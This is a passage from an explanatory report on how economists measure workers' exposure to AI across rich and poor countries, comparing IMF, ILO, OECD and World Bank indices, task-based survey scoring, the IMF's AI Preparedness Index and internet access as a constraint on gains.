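Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the output of every worker in an exposed, highly complementary job by 20 per cent and eliminates one in ten exposed jobs with low complementarity. For every 100 workers, advanced economies would gain the output of 5.4 extra workers and lose 3.3 jobs. Emerging markets would gain 3.2 and lose 2.4, and low-income countries would gain 1.6 and lose 1.8. Advanced economies would have the largest gains and the largest losses, but also the largest gains relative to their losses.

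This example assumes that every country uses AI equally. Low-income countries score low on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, so they would probably get less of the gain. Slow adoption at home would spare some jobs, but not all. Pizzinelli and colleagues point out that workers can lose work when foreign firms use AI for tasks that they used to send abroad.

The possible gains and losses also fall on different people within a country. In all six countries, exposed jobs with low complementarity are spread fairly evenly across pay levels, while those with high complementarity are concentrated among the best-paid workers, especially in the emerging economies. AI could therefore raise inequality within an emerging economy even if it barely raises average income.

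How much a country loses depends partly on whether displaced workers can move into the jobs that AI improves. Cazzaniga and colleagues found that in Brazil and the United Kingdom, more than a third of the college-educated workers who left exposed, low-complementarity jobs for another kind of work moved into high-complementarity ones. Workers without a degree made that move less often. In Italy, however, Dalla Zuanna and colleagues found that workers leaving replaceable jobs went more often to less exposed work than to complementary work, and often gained less in pay from the move. These job changes happened before AI was in wide use, when workers in exposed jobs were not all looking for new ones at once.

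### Why clerks and professionals differ

Clerical workers are about as exposed as managers, but they have the highest adjusted exposure scores of any major group. Their work tends to be structured, their training is shorter and they make fewer decisions with serious consequences. Clerical occupations also vary little, so few are well above the group's low average complementarity with AI.

When the IMF's economists discount exposure for complementarity, a different kind of work looks most at risk. In the top tenth of occupations by ordinary exposure, 86 per cent of workers are in non-routine cognitive jobs, but in the top tenth by adjusted exposure, 69 per cent are in routine jobs. This revives the earlier fear that computers would replace office clerks.

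An index from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which measures the gap between what a job demands and what current AI can do, also separates clerks from senior professionals. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that almost no gap remains for billing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers, while chief executives, psychiatrists, lawyers and judges are among the most protected.

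Some high-skill service occupations, however, are at risk of being replaced by AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues describe technicians (major group 3) as generally exposed to AI with low complementarity. In Canada, doctors, secondary school teachers and electrical engineers have high complementarity, but economists and computer programmers have low complementarity despite their education. About 37 per cent of Canadians with a bachelor's degree are in exposed jobs with low complementarity, compared with 25 per cent of those with a high school education or less. Graduates are also more likely to be in jobs that AI could improve.

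### How solid the protection is

Professionals' protection depends heavily on the training their jobs require, which gives them a high average complementarity score despite very low scores for responsibility and physical conditions. Pizzinelli and colleagues tested this by leaving out one component at a time. Across all occupations, complementarity and exposure have a weak positive correlation of 0.17. Without the skills component, which covers training, the correlation becomes negative, at −0.21, and professionals are the only major group whose rank changes much.

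The measure counts training on the grounds that a profession with long courses can add AI to the curriculum. Dalla Zuanna and colleagues call this "a rather strong assumption". Long training might equally make a profession a target, because employers save more by replacing expensive workers. And since the most exposed jobs tend to require the most training (the correlation is 0.72), this component lowers the exposure score most where exposure is highest. The rest of the measure also depends on the researchers' judgement, since they chose 11 of 57 contexts and weighted the six components equally.

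There is some evidence that judges and surgeons are harder to replace. *Follow the money* (2024) measures exposure by the products that AI startups are developing. Magistrate judges and paediatric surgeons have low scores, even though generative AI could in principle already do some of a judge's information processing. Investors seem to expect little demand for an automated judge. The OECD's index also rates judges as protected, but because current AI falls short of what the job demands. That technical barrier could disappear much faster than a social one.

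The social barrier could weaken too, if AI becomes more accurate and people come to trust it, or grow stronger if the technology proves unreliable or provokes a backlash. Pizzinelli and colleagues call its future highly uncertain, and they allow for a weaker barrier with a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

$$C\text{-}AIOE_i = AIOE_i \times \bigl(1 - w(\theta_i - \theta_{MIN})\bigr)$$

Setting *w* to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 removes the protection. At 0.5, the judge's score in the earlier example rises from 0.58 to 0.76 and the clerk's from 0.77 to 0.86, which halves the difference between them. Substantial gaps between advanced economies and most emerging ones also remain at this setting. If trust in AI grows, the risk of replacement would therefore rise most in countries with many professionals.

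Trust in AI may not grow at the same pace everywhere. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that low-income countries with few doctors might welcome medical consultations by AI, because many patients there have no doctor to see. Yet the measure applies complementarity scores based on American data to every country, so it could overstate how protected doctors are in the places that have the fewest of them, though patients there might benefit greatly from AI consultations.

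Not every worker is safe in an occupation that is well protected from replacement by AI. Workers benefit only if they can use AI well, and Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that those who cannot may lose work even while demand for their occupation grows. Cazzaniga and colleagues add that higher productivity could reduce the number of people needed even in jobs that AI strongly complements.

### Evidence on professionals who use AI

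Trials show that AI can help people do office work. In their 2025 review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. But more than 70 per cent of the experimental studies involve simple, well-defined tasks. For complex tasks, which make up much of professional work, the evidence is mixed on whether AI helps skilled workers more than less skilled ones.

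Workers can lose their jobs even when AI makes them more productive. If lawyers draft contracts 25 per cent faster, a firm can take on 25 per cent more contracts with the same staff, or do the same amount of work with 20 per cent fewer lawyers. The choice depends on how many more contracts clients want at the new price, which a trial of the tool cannot measure.

The effect may also depend on seniority. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) scores individual tasks for exposure to AI and compares the scores with recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's language model. A judge's reading of pleadings and motions gets the maximum score of 1, and people already use Claude for it. A lawyer's presentation of a case to a judge and jury scores 0, with no recorded use. In many law firms, juniors do most of the reading and seniors do most of the talking in court. The IMF's measure gives juniors and seniors the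 same complementarity because they have the same occupation.

Some early employment data fit this concern. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite evidence that demand for novices fell in the United States and on online freelance platforms, including in work that AI was supposed to complement, but that effects in Denmark were below 1 per cent. On the freelance platforms, demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent. Georgieva saw no apparent impact on the job market as a whole by October 2026. So far, the evidence supports the IMF's distinction better for experienced professionals than for beginners.

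### Why the IMF counts 60 per cent and the ILO 34

The IMF's exposure estimate of 60 per cent for advanced economies and the ILO's 34 per cent for high-income countries differ mainly because they use different cut-offs. About half of all occupations are above the IMF's median by definition, while only 112 of 436 pass the fixed thresholds that Gmyrek and colleagues use. With a stricter cut-off, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give a figure of 5.5 per cent for jobs with high exposure in high-income countries and 0.4 per cent in low-income ones.

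The IMF's figure of 60 per cent is best read as the share of workers in advanced economies who are in the more exposed half of occupations. Because the cut-off is the median score, the figure cannot show how much work AI can do. If AI became twice as capable at everything, every score would rise, and so would the median, and the IMF would still find 60 per cent. Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the Felten index was "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers.

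The Felten index measures how far AI overlaps with the abilities a job requires, while the ILO–NASK index measures how far AI could automate the job's tasks. Lawyers count towards the IMF's 60 per cent because they need abilities that AI has, but the ILO's 34 per cent excludes them because their tasks have fairly low automation scores.

In the IMF's figures, exposed jobs that AI is likely to help are 1.7 times as common in advanced economies as in emerging markets, and jobs it might replace are 1.4 times as common. The World Bank's comparison of high-income countries with all others found a larger gap for automation than for augmentation, with ratios of 3.2 and 1.2. The IMF's group of helped workers consists largely of managers and professionals, who are scarce in poorer countries, while the ILO's includes shopkeepers and taxi drivers, who are common everywhere. Whether rich countries have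 a large advantage in jobs that AI could improve therefore depends on which of these workers it actually helps.

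## The same occupation involves different tasks in different countries

Most exposure indices give each occupation one score and use it for every country. The ILO–NASK scores are based on Polish tasks and the IMF's on American data on abilities, so using either set in Ghana assumes that accountants there do the same work as accountants in Poland or the United States. Yet one accountant may spend the day building forecasts in a spreadsheet while another copies paper receipts into a ledger. AI could already speed up much of the first accountant's work, but it could do little for the second until someone scans the receipts.

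The ILO research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) links such differences to education, the structure of the economy, how firms organise production and the amount of informal work. It therefore considers American task data an imperfect guide to other countries. If people in poorer countries do fewer of the tasks that AI is good at, scores that assume an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere overstate their exposure, and the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries is wider than job titles indicate.

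### Surveys of what workers do

To test the assumption, researchers need to ask workers in many countries about their tasks in much the same way. Three surveys come close.

| Survey | Run by | Countries | People interviewed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAAC | OECD | 40, mostly high-income | National samples aged 16–65 | 2011–2018 and 2022–2023 |
| STEP | World Bank | 12 low- and middle-income | Urban residents aged 15–64 | 2012–2014 |
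| China Urban Labor Survey | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | China | Urban residents | 2016 and 2023 |

The Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC) includes questions about work and tests of literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. The Skills Toward Employment and Productivity (STEP) survey has similar questions about work but simpler answer options. For example, PIAAC interviewers ask how often people use email at work, with five possible answers from "never" to "every day", while STEP interviewers ask only whether the job requires it.

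*Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) combines the three surveys to measure exposure in 53 countries. The table shows the countries and years it uses. The Asian Development Bank, where Park works, published a version in January 2026 as *Workers' Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages*.

### Scoring workers instead of job titles

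The economists started from the 52 abilities in the Felten index. The surveys don't directly measure abilities like inductive reasoning, so they inferred workers' use of them from 18 questions about activities such as reading manuals, filling in forms, giving presentations and writing code. They kept 35 abilities, dropping those that had little to do with AI and that the survey answers predicted poorly.

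They first used American data to estimate how the answers relate to each ability:

$$Y_{jo} = \sum_n \beta_{jn} Q^n_{io} + \varepsilon_{io}$$

Here *Y<sub>jo</sub>* measures how much occupation *o* relies on ability *j*, according to O\*NET. *Q<sup>n</sup><sub>io</sub>* is the answer of worker *i* to question *n*, and the weight *β<sub>jn</sub>* shows how strongly that answer goes with the ability. The team then applied the weights to each worker's own answers:

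$$AIE_{io} = \frac{1}{Y_o} \sum_{j=1}^{35} A_j \Bigl( \sum_n \hat\beta_{jn} Q^n_i \Bigr)$$

*A<sub>j</sub>* is the ability's exposure to AI in the Felten index, and *Y<sub>o</sub>* is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation.

Take oral comprehension, which has an AI exposure of 0.67. Planning one's own activities every day adds 0.260 to a worker's estimated use of this ability, and emailing every day adds 0.183. Suppose two accountants both plan their own days and never give presentations, but only one uses email. Their contributions from oral comprehension are:

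- With email: (0.260 + 0.183) × 0.67 = 0.30
- Without email: 0.260 × 0.67 = 0.17

The two accountants have the same job title but different scores. Using email at all affects the score much more than how often a person uses it, since even emailing less than once a month adds 0.174.

Across American occupation groups, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the Felten index, so the 18 questions capture most of what the original measures. But the team learned the weights from differences between occupations and then applied them to differences within occupations, where they may not hold. People who email tend to work in offices, where oral comprehension matters. An accountant who never emails still has to understand what clients say, yet the formula moves that accountant's score towards a bricklayer's. It may therefore understate exposure where office workers do skilled work on paper.

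### A wider gap between rich and poor countries

If each occupation gets the same exposure score in every country, average exposure in the least developed countries surveyed is about 0.5 standard deviations below the American average, using the standard deviation among American workers. If scores are based on workers' own tasks instead, the gap is about 0.8. Assuming American scores follow a bell curve, the average worker in those countries has about the same exposure as an American at the 31st percentile when scored by job title, and at the 21st percentile when scored by tasks.

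Lewandowski and colleagues describe this as the gap between low-income and high-income countries, but their poorest group is mostly lower-middle-income countries such as Ghana, Bolivia and Vietnam. Kenya is the poorest country surveyed, so the result does not cover poorer countries such as Burundi or Mozambique.

The economists then split each country's difference from the United States into a part due to tasks and a part due to the mix of jobs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of American workers have office jobs with an average exposure of 0.5, and the rest average −0.75, which makes the American average zero. In a poorer country, 40 per cent have office jobs averaging −0.3 and the rest average −1.0, for an overall average of −0.72. This difference has three parts:

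- Tasks (American job mix, with the change in scores): 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.58
- Job mix (American scores, with the change in job shares): −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.75) = −0.25
- Interaction: −0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × (−0.25) = +0.11

The interaction is positive because office scores fall most, and the poorer country has fewer office workers for that fall to affect.

In the real data, tasks account for 78 per cent of the variation between countries, job mix for 31 per cent and the interaction between them for −9 per cent. The paper's headline split of 78 per cent for tasks and 22 per cent for job mix counts the interaction as part of job mix. Counting it as part of tasks would be just as defensible and would give 69 per cent for tasks and 31 per cent for job mix.

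Two of the team's choices probably increase the share attributed to tasks. Because STEP covers only towns and cities, the team left skilled farmers out of the data for every country. Farming is one of the largest differences in job mix between rich and poor countries, so including it would give job mix a bigger role. The team also used broad occupation groups, about 40 in most countries. If two countries have different proportions of loan officers and police detectives within one of these groups, that counts as a difference in tasks rather than jobs.

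### An unexplained revision

The 78 per cent figure is also much higher than the same three economists' first estimate. In March 2025, *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* attributed about 47 per cent of the variation between countries to tasks. The October version does not explain the change.

The March version covered 50 surveyed countries, according to the authors' Polish summary, *Ekspozycja pracowników na sztuczną inteligencję (SI) a poziom rozwoju gospodarczego* (2025), and the October version covered 53. Adding three countries seems unlikely to have moved the result by 31 percentage points, so the authors probably also changed the method or how they treated the survey answers. The share attributed to information and communications technology (ICT) also fell, from 50–64 per cent in March to 24–45 per cent in October, while the share for human capital rose from 11 to 17 per cent.

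In both versions, differences in tasks widen the gap in AI exposure between rich and poor countries. A cautious reading is that these differences account for roughly half or more of the variation in exposure outside farming.

### Managers and professionals differ most

Task differences between countries are largest in high-skill service occupations. The AI exposure of managers, professionals and technicians rises clearly with national income. Clerks are the most exposed group at every level of national income. Their exposure changes little across most income levels and then rises sharply in the richest countries, particularly in Scandinavia. The exposure of cleaners, labourers and others in elementary occupations shows no consistent pattern.

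Poorer countries have fewer managers and professionals than rich ones, and those they have do less of the work that overlaps with AI. Scores that give an occupation the same exposure in every country capture only the first difference. They are most misleading for the jobs that the IMF expects AI to help, and least misleading for clerical jobs, which it considers easier to replace.

### Computers and skills

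To explain the differences, Lewandowski and colleagues compared workers' exposure with their education, literacy, occupation and industry, and with how many people in that industry use computers, which they call ICT intensity. ICT intensity accounts for 24 to 45 per cent of the variation between countries, occupation for about 19 per cent, and human capital, mainly education and literacy, for about 17 per cent.

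ICT's share depends on which measure of national development the analysis includes. With GDP per person, ICT accounts for 41 per cent and GDP itself for less than 1 per cent. If the World Bank's Human Capital Index replaces GDP per person, ICT's share falls to 24 per cent, while the index accounts for 16 per cent and workers' own human capital for 17 per cent. Together, the two skill measures then account for more than ICT. Countries with many computers also tend to have good schools, so the data cannot clearly separate the contribution of computers from that of skills.

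The ICT result also partly reflects how exposure is measured. The exposure score uses answers about email, spreadsheets and programming, and the answers about email help to predict nearly all of the 35 abilities, so workers in industries with more computers will almost inevitably score higher. A comparison at one point in time cannot show that giving an office computers would change what its staff do.

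There is better evidence that tasks change as technology spreads. Among 13 high-income countries with two rounds of detailed PIAAC data, exposure rose between the 2010s and early 2020s in all but Hungary. The increases came mainly from changes in tasks within occupations rather than changes in the mix of jobs. They tended to be larger where exposure started lower, as in Slovakia and Italy. Exposure might rise in the same way in poorer countries as offices computerise, but these data cover only high-income countries.

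### Estimates for countries without surveys

The economists also predicted exposure for 55 countries the surveys do not cover, bringing the total to 108. For each major occupation group, they estimated how exposure varies with characteristics such as GDP per person, internet use, university enrolment and urbanisation. They made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya.

| Income group | Share of employment | Share of the most exposed quarter | Share of the least exposed quarter |
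|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 25.9% | 59.1% | 11.9% |
| Upper-middle-income | 34.0% | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| Low- and lower-middle-income | 40.2% | 16.7% | 61.8% |

These shares cover the 94 countries with suitable employment data, including China, which the ILO–NASK country estimates leave out. But the figures for India, Brazil, Bangladesh, Pakistan and South Africa are predictions from a model that uses national income, so they are not independent evidence that exposure rises with income. The model could also miss much of the difference if India's office workers do more computer work than the country's income would suggest, perhaps because so many serve foreign clients.

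### A separate adjustment by the ILO and World Bank

Gmyrek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the ILO–NASK index. They used surveys from 46 countries to measure computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work (such as reading documents and solving problems) and non-routine interpersonal work (such as advising and negotiating). They then estimated how exposure varies with these four measures, using data from all the countries together, and replaced each occupation's fixed score with a score for each country, predicted from the occupation's tasks there.

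After adjusting for differences in tasks between countries, exposure rose more steeply with national income. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell sharply in the exposure ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. In high-income countries, the amount of analytical work in a job generally increases from gradient 1 to gradient 3. In middle-income countries, it is lower and varies less between gradients, and exposed jobs involve more manual work.

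After adjusting for differences in tasks between countries, the researchers conclude that standard indices overstate exposure in poorer countries. However, they did not sort occupations into new gradients, so their shares of exposed jobs do not reflect this adjustment.

The researchers could compare detailed occupations in only seven countries: Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The relationship between AI exposure and tasks was quite similar across these countries, although Chilean workers did more interpersonal work, and Poles in less exposed jobs used computers less than Belgians. Large differences appeared only when the comparison included poorer countries, for which the researchers had to use broader occupation groups and weaker data.

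### Thin data from the poorest countries

STEP supplies most of the evidence on poorer countries, and its interviews took place about a decade before the latest PIAAC round. Some of the measured difference between office work in Ghana and Belgium may therefore reflect changes between 2013 and 2023. Lewandowski and colleagues allow for a general rise in exposure over time, but they estimate it almost entirely from richer countries, with China the main exception. If computer use has grown faster in poorer countries than in richer ones since the STEP interviews, exposure in poorer countries is now higher than estimated.

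STEP's urban samples could bias the results in the opposite direction, because a rural school or health post probably has fewer computers than one in the capital. The team reweighted the data to match the national mix of jobs, which corrects the share of teachers but still leaves rural teachers represented by urban ones.

The surveys' questions also differ. PIAAC interviewers ask how often people give presentations to five or more listeners, while STEP interviewers ask whether the job involves formal presentations to clients or colleagues. STEP has no equivalent of PIAAC's questions about planning your own activities and organising your own time. When Lewandowski and colleagues used only the questions and answers available in STEP, their ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking based on the fullest data. The broad contrast between rich and poor countries might still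 hold despite these differences in the data, but small differences between countries may not be real.

An average of 38 per cent of STEP respondents did not answer the reading questions, but almost all answered the questions about computers, which have the same wording in STEP and PIAAC. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore used PIAAC data to estimate how computer use relates to each kind of task, then predicted STEP workers' other tasks from their computer use. Earlier research by Julieta Caunedo and co-authors found that such predictions correlate strongly with the answers STEP respondents did give.

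Even so, this study estimates the analytical work of Ghanaian or Laotian employees from their computer use. A manager who solves difficult problems without a computer would appear to do little analysis. The two teams used different exposure indices and statistical methods, but their results are less independent than this suggests because both relied on PIAAC and STEP.

### How job mix can explain 91 per cent

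Murugan and colleagues attribute 91 per cent of the variation in national exposure to the white-collar share. But they give each occupation the same score in every country, so differences in national exposure can come only from the job mix. Their result therefore need not contradict the finding that tasks matter most.

With the two invented scores from the earlier example, 0.45 for white-collar work and 0.15 for everything else, national exposure is

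$$n_i = 0.15 + 0.30\,w_i$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the white-collar share. That share would explain 100 per cent of the variation, however different the work of an Indian and an American manager might be. The real figure is 91 per cent because Murugan and colleagues used 40 occupation groups, whose scores also vary within white-collar and other work.

Replacing the ILO–NASK scores with those of Eloundou and co-authors barely changes the country ranking, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two versions. This doesn't test the assumption that an occupation involves the same tasks in every country, because both indices give each occupation the same score everywhere.

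Suppose instead that white-collar workers in India score 0.35 because they do fewer tasks suited to AI. India's average falls only from 0.192 to 0.178, because just 14 per cent of its workers are in white-collar jobs. The mix of jobs can therefore affect a country's average more than differences in office workers' tasks do, even when those differences are large. This makes the white-collar share a useful approximation for comparing whole workforces. But researchers need to know what managers, nurses or engineers in a poorer country do at work to judge what AI could do for them.

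### Protection or missed gains

A low task-based score could mean that workers are safe from AI or that they have little to gain from it. Lewandowski and colleagues do not try to determine which, because their measure of overlap with AI does not separate automation from augmentation.

Paper-based work gives workers some protection from automation. A firm cannot automate its bookkeeping while the records are on paper, and where wages are low, the savings may not justify the cost of scanning them. But this protection would fade as firms digitise for other reasons, such as tax filing or online banking. It also looks weakest for clerks, who have the highest exposure at every level of national income.

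Missed gains seem the bigger concern for managers and professionals, whom the IMF most expects AI to help. Gmyrek and colleagues argue that the benefits of AI may be limited in poorer countries because jobs there involve less analytical work. They also think AI could improve some of these jobs by giving more workers access to expertise, if governments adopt the right policies and build the digital infrastructure.

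The scores cover only the tasks people already do, so they leave out work that AI could make possible. A clinic manager who never analyses stock records, because nobody there has the time or training, gets a low score for analytical work. If an AI tool could use those records to predict which medicines will run out, the clinic might gain more than a hospital that already employs an analyst.

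## Who is prepared to use AI: readiness scores and internet access

An accountant whose tasks suit AI still needs electricity, an internet connection, some training and an employer who will pay for the tool in order to use it. Economists have tried to measure these conditions by scoring countries on their preparedness for AI. More recently, they have checked whether workers in exposed jobs have internet access.

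### How the IMF scores preparedness

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) gives each country a score between 0 and 1. According to the fund's methodology note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, the index covers 174 economies in 2023. Its four groups of indicators use data from eight institutions, including the World Bank, the United Nations and the World Economic Forum.

| Group | Indicators | Examples | Weight of each indicator |
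|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Internet users, cost of access, secure servers, reliability of the post | 2.5% |
| Human capital and labour-market policy | 11 | Schooling, digital skills, science graduates, flexible wages, retraining, social protection | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, credit to businesses, tariffs, free movement of capital and people | 4.2% |
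| Regulation and ethics | 2 | How well the law adapts to digital business, quality of government | 12.5% |

The IMF first puts every indicator on a common scale:

$$s = \frac{x - x_{min}}{x_{max} - x_{min}}$$

Here *x* is the country's own figure, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest figures for any country. If 40 in every 100 people use the internet in one country, and the lowest and highest figures are 10 and 100, that country scores (40 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.33. The score measures a country's position relative to others, so it can fall while the country's internet use is rising, if the leading country's use grows faster.

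The IMF then averages the indicators within each group and averages the four groups. Because the groups count equally, an indicator has less weight if its group contains more indicators. The weights in the table follow from the IMF's list of indicators. If a country's score for how well its law adapts to digital business rises by 0.2, its AIPI rises by 0.025. Internet use alone would raise the AIPI by that much only if the country went from the lowest rate in the world to the highest.

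That legal score is also based on opinion, because both indicators in the regulation group come from surveys of perceptions, as do ten of the index's 29 indicators overall. The IMF links to World Economic Forum charts of survey answers from 2017 to 2019, so some of the opinions behind a 2023 score probably predate ChatGPT. The IMF advises readers to use the index to find areas for improvement rather than to rank countries.

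None of the indicators measures the use of AI. The closest is a UN measure of research papers and patents on frontier technologies.

### More exposed countries are better prepared

NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported the scores below when the IMF put the index online. The 2023 edition is the latest, and the BIS was still using it in 2026. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Uzbekistan, because it had less than a quarter of the data for one of the four groups. It did not change the other scores.

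| Country | IMF group | AIPI score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Advanced | 0.80 |
| Denmark | Advanced | 0.78 |
| United States | Advanced | 0.77 |
| China | Emerging | 0.63 |
| India | Emerging | 0.49 |
| Sri Lanka | Emerging | 0.43 |
| Bangladesh | Low-income | 0.38 |

The World Bank places Bangladesh one step higher, among the lower-middle-income countries, so its score may flatter the low-income group.

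Cazzaniga and colleagues compared the index with the share of workers in high-exposure jobs in 125 countries. Advanced economies and some emerging ones have high values for both. Low-income countries have low values for both and lag in all four groups of indicators. Their digital infrastructure and digital skills are a particular concern.

This pattern would widen the gap between countries if preparedness determines how much of AI's potential they realise. Exposed jobs with high complementarity make up 27 per cent of employment in advanced economies and 8 per cent in low-income countries, a ratio of 3.4. If each group realised a share of this potential equal to an AIPI score, using the American score of 0.77 for advanced economies and Bangladesh's 0.38 for low-income countries, AI would help in 27 × 0.77 = 20.8 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 8 × 0.38 = 3.0 per cent in low-income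 ones. The ratio would double to 6.8. But an AIPI score is not an adoption rate, so the reliability of this estimate depends on how well the index predicts adoption.

### Preparedness or general development

Most of what the AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) covers improves as countries get richer. In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) examined which national characteristics go with gains from AI. They could use only the index's regulation group because the other three groups follow income too closely to separate their effects from those of being rich.

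The scores also reflect countries' histories. Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, tested 67 historical, political and economic characteristics as predictors of the AIPI. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the strongest predictors, and countries with frequent coups and revolutions tended to have lower scores. Because the AIPI depends so much on conditions in 1960, it probably measures general development more than anything specific to AI.

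Countries with similar economies can still score differently. Mandon predicted each country's AIPI from its economic complexity (*ECI*), a measure of how varied and sophisticated its exports and research are:

$$AIPI_i = \alpha + \beta\, ECI_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The last term, *ε<sub>i</sub>*, is the actual score minus the predicted score. Mandon called a country an overperformer if this difference was positive and its score was above both the average and the median for its income group. Singapore and Denmark qualified among the rich countries, China and Malaysia among the upper-middle-income ones, and Ghana, India and Rwanda among the poorer ones.

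Mandon found that regulation and ethics contributed strongly to overperformance in every income group. The design of the IMF's index may partly explain this. Two opinion-based indicators make up a quarter of the total score, so a favourable view of a country's government can raise its score substantially.

Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can hide an important weakness. They recalculated the index with principal component analysis, which sets weights according to how indicators vary together, and got almost identical results. However, this tested only the weights within each of the four groups of indicators, because they still added up the groups equally. And if the indicators all rise together, different weights will give similar scores whether or not the indicators matter for AI.

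Averaging also lets a high score in one group offset a low score in another. For example, a country that scores 0.4 in all four groups would have the same AIPI, 0.4, as one that scores 0.1 for digital infrastructure and 0.5 for everything else, even though the second would have hardly any usable internet. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root would leave the first country at 0.40 and lower the second to 0.33. This method seems closer to the IMF economists' view that infrastructure is of limited use without a skilled workforce.

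National scores also hide differences within countries, a criticism of the index made by ICTworks, a blog about technology in development. Bangladesh's score of 0.38, for example, applies to both a bank in Dhaka and a village shop.

### Thin evidence that the index predicts adoption

Cazzaniga and colleagues supported their choice of indicators by comparing each set with the share of workers employed in information and communications in 142 countries. Within the three country income groups, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. Digital infrastructure and human capital were strongly correlated with the sector's share of employment in low-income countries, while regulation and innovation were more strongly correlated with it in advanced economies. But a large workforce in this sector doesn't necessarily mean that AI is widely used, and it may be a cause of good infrastructure as much as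 a result.

Fan and Nguyen used records of conversations with Claude to estimate the value of the working time that AI saves in each country, relative to GDP. Across 86 countries, the regulation score was the strongest predictor of this value. The estimated value was also higher in countries with larger service sectors.

The finding suggests that well-run countries use AI more, but it does not show that new AI laws would increase use. Half of the regulation score depends on how well people think the law keeps up with digital business, and they may answer more favourably where digital firms are already thriving. The other half reflects the general quality of government. The finding is also based on use of one company's product.

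The Milken Institute, an American think tank, found something similar using its Global Opportunity Index and data on firms' use of AI. Transparency and public governance, which includes control of corruption, was most strongly associated with deeper adoption. Access to finance was also important, and in most countries more than a third of firms named upfront costs as a major barrier.

Neither comparison is evidence about growth. Fan and Nguyen warn that the value of time saved is not a direct estimate of the effect on GDP. Because the IMF has published scores for only one year, economists can't yet test whether countries that become better prepared later adopt more AI or grow faster.

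Another well-known measure is the AI Readiness Index of the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Mandon explains that it assesses how ready governments are to use AI in public services, while the AIPI is meant to cover the whole economy. The 2025 edition of the Oxford index has 69 indicators in six groups, including policy capacity and the public sector's adoption of AI. A health ministry planning an AI service might find it more useful than the AIPI. For questions about jobs, the AIPI has the advantage of including retraining and social protection, which Cazzaniga and colleagues present as an improvement on earlier indices.

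### A buffer or a bottleneck in Latin America

*Buffer or Bottleneck* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) examines which workers in Latin America and the Caribbean have the technology that AI requires. A lack of technology could be a buffer that protects jobs, because an office cannot give paper files to a language model. It could also be a bottleneck that blocks gains, because a teacher without a computer cannot use AI to prepare lessons.

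The study combined exposure scores with household and labour force surveys, then adjusted the results for how likely each worker was to have access to digital technology. The ILO's news release about the study, *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*, puts the share of exposed jobs at 26 to 38 per cent. A lack of digital technology held back about 17 million jobs, nearly half of those that AI could augment. The problem was worse in the region's poorer countries.

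The bottleneck was therefore large. The buffer turned out to be small, because most workers whose jobs AI could automate already had the technology.

### The extension to 49 countries

Gmyrek and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with the newer ILO–NASK scores for 49 countries, which have 43 per cent of the world's workers.

Surveys recorded internet access in 31 of the countries. The Latin American and West African surveys asked whether the household had a connection, while those in richer countries asked individuals about their use of computers, phones and tablets outside work. The researchers derived an equivalent measure from the individual answers and checked it in Chile, which had both kinds of survey. The measure they chose put 97.2 per cent of Chileans online, compared with 97.4 per cent in the household survey.

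The other 18 countries, including India, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Mexico, had no usable data on internet access. The researchers estimated access with a statistical model that used each worker's sex, age, education, occupation and industry, along with national figures such as internet use, electricity access and GDP per person. If the model gave a shop assistant a 40 per cent chance of being online, that worker counted as 0.4 of a connected worker and 0.6 of an unconnected one.

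The model correctly classified 83 per cent of the people whose internet access was known, but in a country like Chile, guessing that everyone is online would be right 97 per cent of the time. The model is also untested in India, where accuracy matters most because India's figures are predictions and its workforce is by far the largest in the sample.

Across the 49 countries, 441.8 million jobs are in the two gradients that lean towards augmentation. Workers without internet access hold 66.9 million of these jobs, or 15.1 per cent. The total includes rich countries where almost everyone is connected, and the sample covers only about a third of employment in low-income countries, so the share in the poorest countries is much higher.

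Mali is an extreme case. About 12 per cent of its jobs are exposed to AI, but only about a tenth of the people in those jobs are online, so 1.2 per cent of workers have both an exposed job and internet access. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online.

The difference is just as large within a single occupation. Shop assistants are nearly as common in Guinea-Bissau as in Poland, which is one reason the two countries look similar in augmentation exposure. But almost all Polish shop assistants have internet access, compared with 4.3 per cent of those in Guinea-Bissau. Shop assistants with internet access therefore make up 6.7 per cent of employment in Poland and 0.2 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Rich and poor countries have nearly equal shares of jobs that AI could augment, but most of that similarity disappears when only workers with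 internet access are counted.

### Why losses could arrive before gains

The workers whom AI could replace are much better connected than most of those whom it could help.

| Exposed workers | Share online |
|---|---|
| Shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau | 4.3% |
| Car, taxi and van drivers in Guinea-Bissau | 7.8% |
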